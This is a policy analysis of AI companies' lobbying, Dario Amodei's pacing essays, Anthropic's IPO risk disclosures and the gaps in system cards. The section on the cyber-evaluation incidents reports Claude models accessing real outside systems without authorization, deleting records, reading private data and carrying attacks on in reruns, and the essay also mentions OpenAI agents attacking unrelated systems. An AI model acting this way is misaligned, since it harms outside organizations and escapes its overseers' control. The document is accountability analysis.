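The charge of regulatory capture fits Anthropic better than any other company, but it still fits poorly. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to weaken SB 1047, mainly by dropping the new agency and most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having, though he was not certain. A company trying to impose costs on its rivals would not normally ask for weaker rules. Complying with SB 53 cost Anthropic even less, since the bill resembled what the company already did, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published safety frameworks by then.

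New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that he worried the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to smaller companies. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

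The charge that AI companies profess concern while resisting rules is strongest on pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to override state laws on advanced AI. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Companies have a legitimate complaint about complying with fifty different laws, but that is a reason to pass one good federal law, which this proposal did not include.

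Lobbying disclosures provide limited evidence because federal law requires companies to report how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million, but much of Meta's spending was unrelated to AI.

Election spending shows more clearly what the donors want. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money rather than OpenAI's. It chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public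 First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

On this record, the evidence for the second charge against OpenAI and Google is stronger than the evidence for the first charge against any company. Meta mostly dismissed the idea of catastrophe, so its opposition was at least consistent with its stated views. Anthropic has supported binding rules more than the others have, usually once the rules had become milder or resembled its own practice. Opposing a particular bill does not prove that a company's concern is fake, since some people with no stake in AI companies also thought SB 1047 was badly designed. But it is reasonable to be somewhat suspicious of a company that repeatedly says it wants regulation and rarely supports a specific bill.

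### A study of the companies' language

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) looked for patterns in how companies write about safety, including what they ask of governments. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, such as "harm," "trust" and "accountability," and kept 25 relevant documents from each company. The collection, which they finished in July 2025, contains 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research pages.

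The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some arrangements of power seem natural. Two of them developed labels for recurring content, such as "developer responsibility," and tested them on samples from each company. The first author then labeled every document. They did the same for style and framing, then compared the results across companies, noting what the documents left out.

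De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but seldom made clear who would be accountable for actual harm. The companies presented their own expertise and committees as reasons to trust them. They compared AI to nuclear power and aviation, and described safety as a process that never finishes, which leaves room for failures. They welcomed regulation in general but were selective about its form. Anthropic wrote in one document that rules should be "as surgical as possible." Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, though it also said that leaving some especially contentious uses of AI to companies would be "undemocratic."

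These findings fit the lobbying record fairly well, but they cannot establish motive. A company that sincerely fears clumsy rules and a company that wants to escape all rules could both ask for "surgical" rules. The word also does not reliably favor industry. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used "surgical" again, this time to argue that any federal pre-emption should be narrow and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

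The sample also omits Meta and xAI and depends partly on how Google ranks search results. Because it excludes pages the researchers considered marketing, it cannot show whether companies describe safety differently to customers. De and colleagues also say they cannot be certain who the documents were meant for. A better way to infer motive from language would be to compare what a company publishes with what it tells officials in private about the same bill. Time's documents made that comparison possible for OpenAI in 2023.

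### Amodei's two essays as policy proposals

Dario Amodei's essays of autumn 2026 are the most detailed recent requests for regulation from the head of an AI company. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thought a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within a year.

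He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to make its competitors do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law now stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

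The legal obstacle in the second step is antitrust law. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly look much like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse." An exemption would be worth money to companies that spend billions trying to overtake one another, but a company that wanted to slow down for safety would also need one, since slowing down alone means falling behind competitors. Amodei openly acknowledges this, writing that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

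The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on November 30 and outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also wants to limit how quickly companies use AI to improve AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

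Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling," leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is firmer than Anthropic's position in June, when it was willing to accept pre-emption if the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. Under that condition, Anthropic's preferred rules could have displaced stricter state rules.

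### Who would gain from the proposals?

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that every proposal in Amodei's September essay benefits Anthropic, and that Amodei will revise the proposals whenever they get in the company's way. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but notes that it did not delay Anthropic's share sale. He also points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model are there because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with fines.

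Karpf's point about advantage is right for some of the proposals. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and had agreed to embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it little extra and its competitors more. Amodei also backs export controls on China, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills he supports for that purpose. The controls would hold back Chinese developers, who compete with Anthropic partly on price. Of Amodei's proposals, this comes closest to a textbook attempt to burden rivals, though there are also national security arguments for it.

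Other proposals would be expensive for Anthropic. Its June framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. This includes Anthropic but exempts startups. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The waiting period would most affect whichever company had the best model, since it would have to keep using an inferior one for research. But the company could apparently still sell the new model in the meantime, and a leader may not mind rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

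Liability is a better test of whether a company is seeking regulatory capture, because regulated companies often want a law under which obeying the rules protects them from lawsuits. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, rejects that protection and says companies should still pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. A company seeking capture would seem to gain little from saying this.

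Amodei answered part of Karpf's objection in November by asking for government testing and the power to block models. Outside evaluators backed by such a law would have more authority than those invited by a company. But lawmakers would still be starting from a proposal from one of the companies they meant to regulate.

Other critics say the plan is too weak. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power and the evaluators but wants a much longer slowdown and an international agreement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted voluntarily would delay it by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout. Both figures come from a model with wide uncertainty.

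In *An open letter to Dario*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) tried to test Amodei's sincerity by asking him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without paying its developer. The law would badly damage Anthropic's business and might well slow the AI race. But people could also strip the safeguards from a published model, so Amodei could refuse out of concern for safety as easily as for revenue. A fairer test would be a law that cost Anthropic a lot of money and had no obvious safety drawback.

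Competitors' reactions count somewhat against the theory that the essays were meant to hurt them. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk quickly supported the September essay, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported it more cautiously. The White House objected. Perhaps the rivals shared Amodei's fears, or thought the rules would protect all the leading companies from newcomers. They could also praise an essay without committing to support a bill. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the second essay, which also announced a training delay. Traders apparently did not expect the plan to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

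### Should lawmakers treat this as ordinary lobbying?

Some people who favor strong AI regulation think lawmakers should stop trying to work out which AI companies mean well. They see an AI company's policy work as corporate lobbying that deserves the same skepticism as an oil company's.

Their argument begins with the cost of building frontier models. To pay for it, a company needs investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect a return. If the company seriously pursued rules that would ruin its profits, these backers could put their money elsewhere and a less scrupulous competitor would take its place. This pressure can shape the work of policy staff even if they aren't cynical. Executives can veto a proposal or cut a budget, and employees who own shares and like their jobs will often drop an unwelcome idea before anyone tells them to.

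In most industries, lawmakers hear from both lobbyists and independent advocates, and know which is which. In AI, the same people move between companies, safety charities and government, so a company's proposal may look like neutral expert advice. People who hold this view particularly dislike turning the companies' own safety frameworks into law, because legislators then choose among options that the companies wrote. GovAI's analysis showed that this has already happened to some extent.

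The main reply is that companies have information that lawmakers need. They know what unreleased models can do, which safeguards have failed and how long a serious test takes. A legislature that ignored them could easily require tests that do not work, or miss a danger. Without OpenAI's August warning about Astra, for instance, officials might have learned of the model's hacking ability only after its release.

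Both sides can be mostly right, because lawmakers can use a company's facts without adopting its recommendations. They can demand test results, question staff under oath and have government scientists examine the models. If Anthropic says a test for bioweapons knowledge takes six weeks, lawmakers can ask other experts to check the figure, and they don't have to give special weight to Anthropic's view on whether the law should require the test.

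Amodei's position on liability is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the lobbying argument, in which a company never proposes anything that could cost it money. But proposing a law in an essay is easy, and once Congress takes up a bill containing these principles, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to decide whether to defend the expensive parts.

### Political retaliation

Safety positions can create business risks, as Anthropic warned investors in its October IPO filing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that the company listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible consequences of its public positions. The company also said that it had supported political groups and expected to continue. The filing does not name President Trump, who had mocked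 Amodei as a "perfect little angel" the month before.

Some of the damage described in the warning had already happened. Without that, the warning would mean little, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk." In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

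Anthropic told investors that the fight could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, even if it won in court. Commercial motives alone do not easily explain safety positions that exposed the company to these costs, unless it misjudged the reaction or expected its reputation for principle to bring in more business than it lost. The costs also make Amodei's request for government power to block models more striking, because the administration that had punished his company might be the first to use that power. He presumably had this in mind when he asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

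However, the February dispute was over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic had not been punished for endorsing SB 53 or any other bill. The dispute is better evidence of the consequences of refusing a powerful customer than of supporting regulation.

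## What do AI companies tell investors about safety?

Investors who lose money because of a misleading safety statement can sue, whereas lawmakers can do little about one after the fact. Lawyers therefore check every safety claim in a prospectus. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic probably told investors more about the dangers of AI than any other company has.

### Liability for a prospectus

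Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even if no one lied or was careless. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. This gives the banks their own reason to question what a company says about its safeguards.

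According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), Anthropic's base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each. If the prospectus had contained a false claim about safeguards, and the shares fell to $60 when the truth came out, a buyer could sue and recover up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that the company proved had another cause. If the shares became worthless, the company's liability could in theory reach the offering's full value of $81 billion. Companies usually settle such suits for a small fraction of the losses, but even a settlement could far exceed the maximum penalty under SB 53.

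US securities law treats opinions more leniently than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, a company would risk liability by saying "We believe our safeguards are effective" if its own testers had reported the opposite.

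Warning investors about risks helps protect a company from lawsuits. Courts generally don't treat a forecast as misleading if specific warnings accompany it, and investors can't easily claim that a company hid a danger it described at length. Lawyers prefer a long list of specific dangers because general statements that technology is risky give little protection, and investors rarely sue over a prospectus that was too pessimistic.

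However, a warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Shareholders sued both Google and Facebook over such statements, under a different antifraud law. In 2018 Google told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had just found a flaw that exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. An appeals court let the suit go ahead in 2021, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, later settled for $350 million. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The same court let that case proceed in 2023.

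Anthropic told investors in an SEC filing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented," according to ABC News's *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also told them that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

These incentives skew a prospectus's account of safety toward warnings. A company risks little by including a warning and may do so mainly for legal protection. Reassurances expose it to lawsuits, so the few that its lawyers leave in deserve more weight than they would in an advertisement. Researchers can report an encouraging test result in a system card along with its uncertainties, but a securities lawyer may well prefer to leave it out of the prospectus.

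### Publicity before a share sale

Securities law also restricts what a company says outside the prospectus during what lawyers call the "quiet period," so that buyers don't base their decisions on publicity. The main danger is that regulators treat an interview or article as an unlawful offer of shares, since publicity that merely raises interest in the shares can count as an "offer." Regulators may then delay the sale, and buyers may have a year to demand their money back.

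In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders days before the company went public. Google denied that the interview broke securities law, but warned that it might have to buy back shares. It also added the interview to its prospectus, which made it liable for the founders' casual remarks as part of that document.

For Anthropic, the stages were roughly these:

| 2026 | Stage | What the rules allowed |
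|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Confidential draft goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A bare Rule 135 notice of the planned sale |
| June to late October | The SEC reviews the draft | Ordinary business communication and private talks with large investors, but no public offer |
| October 26 to mid-November | The filing is public | Spoken offers and presentations to investors; written offers mostly through the prospectus |
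| From November 19 | The shares trade | Sales to anyone; dealers still have to make the prospectus available for 25 days |

A company that is not yet public may keep releasing factual information about its business, including advertisements, if it has regularly done so before and intends the information for customers rather than investors. A system card for a new model should fit this allowance fairly easily. The allowance does not cover forecasts, so an essay predicting what AI will do to civilization fits poorly.

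Under another rule, a company's statements, including such essays, generally don't count as an offer if the company makes them more than 30 days before the public filing, doesn't mention the sale in them, and takes reasonable steps to stop them circulating further during those 30 days. For Anthropic, the 30 days began on September 26. Amodei's first essay on slowing down had come out two weeks earlier, and the second followed eleven days after trading began. It isn't clear whether the company planned these dates around the rules.

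Anthropic continued to speak publicly about risk in the summer. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that, days after submitting the draft, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Critics of "doom marketing" believe such warnings make the technology seem valuable. If so, they might also make the company's shares more attractive to investors.

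The public had less time with Anthropic's prospectus than the SEC did. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its filing and earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic's filing became public 24 days before trading, so finishing its 240,000 words in time meant reading 10,000 a day. Readers also had to keep up with changes to the text. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment in early November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17, two days before the first trades.

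### Anthropic's warnings

The length of a company's risk factors is a poor measure of its candor about safety. Those in Anthropic's October filing run to 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Meta's ran to 15,600 when it went public as Facebook in 2012. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and much of Anthropic's list is about computing contracts, competition and the unusual way its founders control the company. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found a lot of repetition.

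The best-known warning in Anthropic's filing is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The full sentence is more guarded. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers," and describes the danger as depending on a lack of appropriate safeguards. Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic told investors that some people are worried, but not whether its directors are among them or how likely the directors think a catastrophe is. Amodei has been much more specific in interviews.

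Before Anthropic's filing, the website The State of AI predicted that the company would present the danger of human extinction as a risk of lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation. The site called extinction "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error." It would be a category error because a prospectus covers losses to shareholders, and compensation would be useless to them if everyone died. Anthropic did much of what the site predicted, but it also named the danger itself.

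Anthropic may not have had much choice about including the existential warning in its IPO filing. Reporters had seen the warning in a draft by late September, when The Straits Times published *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). About three weeks earlier, Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had publicly backed Coxon's warning. If the company had left the subject out, shareholders' lawyers could have quoted Hubinger against it.

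Other warnings are more specific and tell investors more about the company:

- Because success depends on having the best models, their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.
- Models write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or the training of later models.
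- As models get better at hiding their aims, the company may become worse at measuring how well aligned they are.
- A catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry is able to cover.

The first of these admissions matters most for judging Anthropic's other safety statements. Anthropic commits to precautions in its safety framework, but it told investors in the filing that competition could make it fall behind on safety. Lawyers would want this warning in any case, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic will fall behind. But the company can hardly dismiss the worry as a misunderstanding by critics when it has raised the same worry with investors.

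Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from the business plan in Anthropic's filing. On his reading, Anthropic expects to use AI to build better AI, expects to lose to its rivals if it can't, and sees slowing down as something the industry should do together. This is consistent with Amodei's essays, but investors were getting a plan for faster progress while the public was hearing a good deal about slowing down.

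Anthropic also made a sales pitch in the filing, predicting that AI would change the economy more than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) also reports that the company presented the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks. An investor could read the filing as both a warning about AI and an argument that buying the shares would help reduce the risks.

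Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation." If someone harmed by one of its models sues, their lawyers can quote years of essays and interviews to show that the company knew what could go wrong. But warning investors makes it harder for them to claim later that the company misled them. A cautious lawyer may therefore conclude that the company should speak frankly about danger only in the prospectus.

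Investors also needed to know who could stop a dangerous release. According to the filing's cover, the founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters, but not on electing the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ordinary shareholders would therefore struggle to force the company to release a model sooner. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Investors can't tell this from a governance chart, because the founders and trustees could also decide that the revenue was worth the risk.

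### One set of incidents in different documents

In 2026 Anthropic had to explain to researchers, the public and investors that several Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the test machines online.

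Anthropic found the incidents in late July, so the June draft of the prospectus could not have covered them. The company published a first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30 and a longer alignment assessment on September 9. By October, Anthropic had to include the incidents in the prospectus or risk repeating Google's mistake.

| | July post | September assessment | Prospectus, as Mills summarizes it |
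|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four | Four |
| Effects mentioned | Access to several hundred rows of one organization's data | Also deleted records, and one person's private information read | Settings changed, and one person's private information read |
| Main explanation | An operational failure | Reckless models and biased reasoning, as well as the setup error | None given |
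| Reassurance | The newest model stopped when it realized the target was real | No goals beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight | The same as in September |

The most important change was in Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," mainly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence that they were not in one, and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what the models believed.

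Anthropic also retracted much of the reassurance it had drawn from one model stopping its attack. When researchers reran that test from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance. In a simulated version of another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic added that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present."

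For a researcher, the failed checks are probably the most serious part of the story, because companies rely on such checks to decide whether a model is safe to release. Mills's summary of the prospectus mentions the unauthorized access and the reassurance, but not the failed checks or Anthropic's change of mind. A short news summary may omit details that are in the filing, which did warn in general terms that models are becoming harder to measure. Still, the selection makes sense for investors, because a lawsuit from a hacked organization is an obvious cost, whereas a flaw in alignment testing affects the share price only if it later causes trouble.

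Press accounts both overstated and understated the incidents. The headline *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) suggests a breakout, although Anthropic had denied that any model deliberately tried to escape. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found the incidents exposed no sensitive information, but Anthropic's own post lists access to login credentials and a database of real data.

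Some commentators wondered why Anthropic published at all. Constellation Research, for example, asked in the full headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether this was "real worry or marketing." The July post did contain some favorable comparisons with the incident OpenAI had disclosed that month. The September assessment is much harder to explain as promotion, because it made Anthropic's models and the company's earlier account look worse while the SEC was reviewing the company's share sale.

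The correction also received less attention than it deserved. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) covered the newly found fourth case in detail but did not mention that Anthropic had changed its explanation of the other three. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned that the number of cases had risen from three to four. Anthropic's account for specialists was the most informative, even though it did not carry the legal liability of a prospectus, so a heavier legal penalty does not guarantee a fuller explanation.

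### Other companies' filings

Most other AI developers tell investors far less about catastrophe. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, first warned in its 2018 annual report that algorithms might be flawed and data biased, and that controversial AI products could hurt its reputation. Alphabet told investors a few months later that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems. Meta's 2023 annual report listed misinformation, discrimination, copyright claims and cybersecurity among the risks of generative AI. These are all ordinary business harms that can lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

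Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If warnings are so easy to add, it is a little odd that the other companies haven't added this one. Their executives may not believe in the danger, as Meta's have often suggested, or their lawyers may not want the word "extinction" associated with a product that has billions of users.

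Differences in disclosure also depend partly on materiality, meaning how much a risk matters to a company's investors. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and filed to sell shares that year, runs rockets and a satellite internet service. A failed model that would ruin Anthropic might end only one of several businesses at either company. The same danger to the public can therefore take up pages in one company's filing and a sentence in another's. Because a short warning may reflect a diverse business rather than carelessness, there are limits to ranking companies by what they tell investors.

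OpenAI does not have to publish risk factors until it files publicly for a share sale. It was preparing for one in September, when Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and growing fast, while also convincing governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A prospectus from OpenAI would be a much better comparison for Anthropic's than any filing from Alphabet or Microsoft, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on AI.

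### Harm to people who own no shares

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that even a perfect prospectus would leave out much of what the public wants to know. Chakravorti points out that the filing presents job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe as risks to Anthropic, and covers harm to everyone else only where it could also affect the company.

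Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks from investigations, court cases, news stories and technical reports. Anthropic's filing has large gaps compared with this register. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention deskilling, the loss of ability that can follow when people let a machine do their work. The register's entries cover a doctor in Poland whose skills declined after heavy use of an algorithm, a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection system wrongly flagged, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material, among other cases.

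Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," about harm to people outside the company. It would have to explain what has worked in practice, including who checks the AI's output and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti argues that shareholders need this information too, because the promised productivity gains may not account for the work of checking.

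The examples are weaker than the general argument, because Claude did not cause these harms and the Kenyan labeling work was for OpenAI. Anthropic could reasonably answer that other companies' mistakes do not belong in its prospectus. A public statement would be more useful if every large developer had to publish one in the same form, so that readers could compare them.

Anthropic also publishes more about harm to others than appears in its prospectus. But its risk reports and system cards focus on catastrophes and the models' abilities. They would probably not cover a clerk who loses the skill to catch an AI's errors, or a tenant rejected by a faulty system.

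Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could provide a basis for the proposal. Delaware law requires such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against their stated public purpose and the interests of people their conduct materially affects. They must also report at least every two years on how they have served those interests. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

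Delaware law requires a company to give that report to its shareholders but doesn't require it to make the report public. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. The Dutch and Kenyan people in the register could not sue to enforce that duty, even if Anthropic had harmed them.

A Public Risk Statement would also need rules for what happens if it is wrong. If there are no consequences, companies can fill it with flattering stories. If anyone named in it can sue, lawyers will write it much as they write risk factors, with a warning for every possibility and few useful findings. It might work better to make companies liable only for false statements of fact, such as the number of serious complaints they received or how often human reviewers overruled a model, and not for honest estimates of future harm.

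## How complete are the companies' own safety reports?

Without a Public Risk Statement, people outside an AI company mostly learn about a model's dangers from its system card. The best cards contain a lot of evidence, some of it embarrassing to the company. But the company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. Outside researchers have found that the weakest part is usually the company's explanation of why the results show the model is safe enough to release.

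### From a test result to a release

System cards mostly cover the same dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the ability to speed up AI research, and signs that a model deceives people or pursues aims of its own. For each danger, readers need to be able to follow the reasoning from the threat to the decision. STREAM, a reporting checklist for tests on chemical and biological weapons, divides the necessary information into six parts:

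1. the threat that the test relates to, and which results would be worrying or reassuring;
2. the number and type of questions, an example, and the marking method;
3. the exact version of the model, its active safeguards, and how the testers tried to get its best performance;
4. the scores and how uncertain they are;
5. a comparison, preferably with human experts;
6. the company's conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

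In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. None of the three companies gave an example question or said what result would change its conclusion.

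Google DeepMind compared Gemini's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

Companies get many of the questions for their in-house tests from outside organizations. In these reports, some came from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Deloitte. A company may therefore have run a test itself even when its report names a respected outside organization. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most published evaluations leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

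A company can defend a release by arguing that the model is too weak to do serious harm or that its safeguards will prevent misuse. Anthropic used both arguments in May 2025. It said Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological knowledge and released the model with stricter safeguards, but judged the smaller Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold that required them. The case for Sonnet 4 depended on where Anthropic had set that threshold and why.

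### Where selection can enter

A company can leave a false impression of safety through its choice of test, even if every number it publishes is accurate. OpenAI gave o3 a version of a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio later ran a harder version that asked for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI probably wasn't hiding anything, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

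A score based on one attempt may badly understate the danger, because attackers can usually try again. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time.

Companies also choose which version of a model to test. In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high ranking on a popular leaderboard, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the one it released. The leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, but a company could also submit a different version for a safety test. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders can't confirm that a company tested the system they are using or published the complete test record.

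Companies can also benefit from releasing a card weeks after the model, because customers will have signed up and reporters will have moved on before anyone can check the claims.

Few people read a 200-page safety report, so what a company puts in the summary largely determines what the public learns. To its credit, Anthropic put two unwelcome findings in the summary of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, note that some of the most important claims aren't test scores. They cite OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model," which no single test could establish.

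### Results before and after safeguards

Suppose researchers ask four models 100 questions about making chemical weapons, first without safeguards and then with them, and count each model's correct answers.

| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | Dangerous knowledge, strong safeguards |
| B | 80 | 60 | Dangerous knowledge, weak safeguards |
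| C | 4 | 4 | Little knowledge, no working safeguards |
| D | 4 | 0 | Little knowledge, strong safeguards |

If a company published only the results after safeguards, A and C would look equally safe, although anyone who got past A's safeguards would have a dangerous tool. Publishing only the results before safeguards would make A and B look equally dangerous, although A may be fit for release and B is not.

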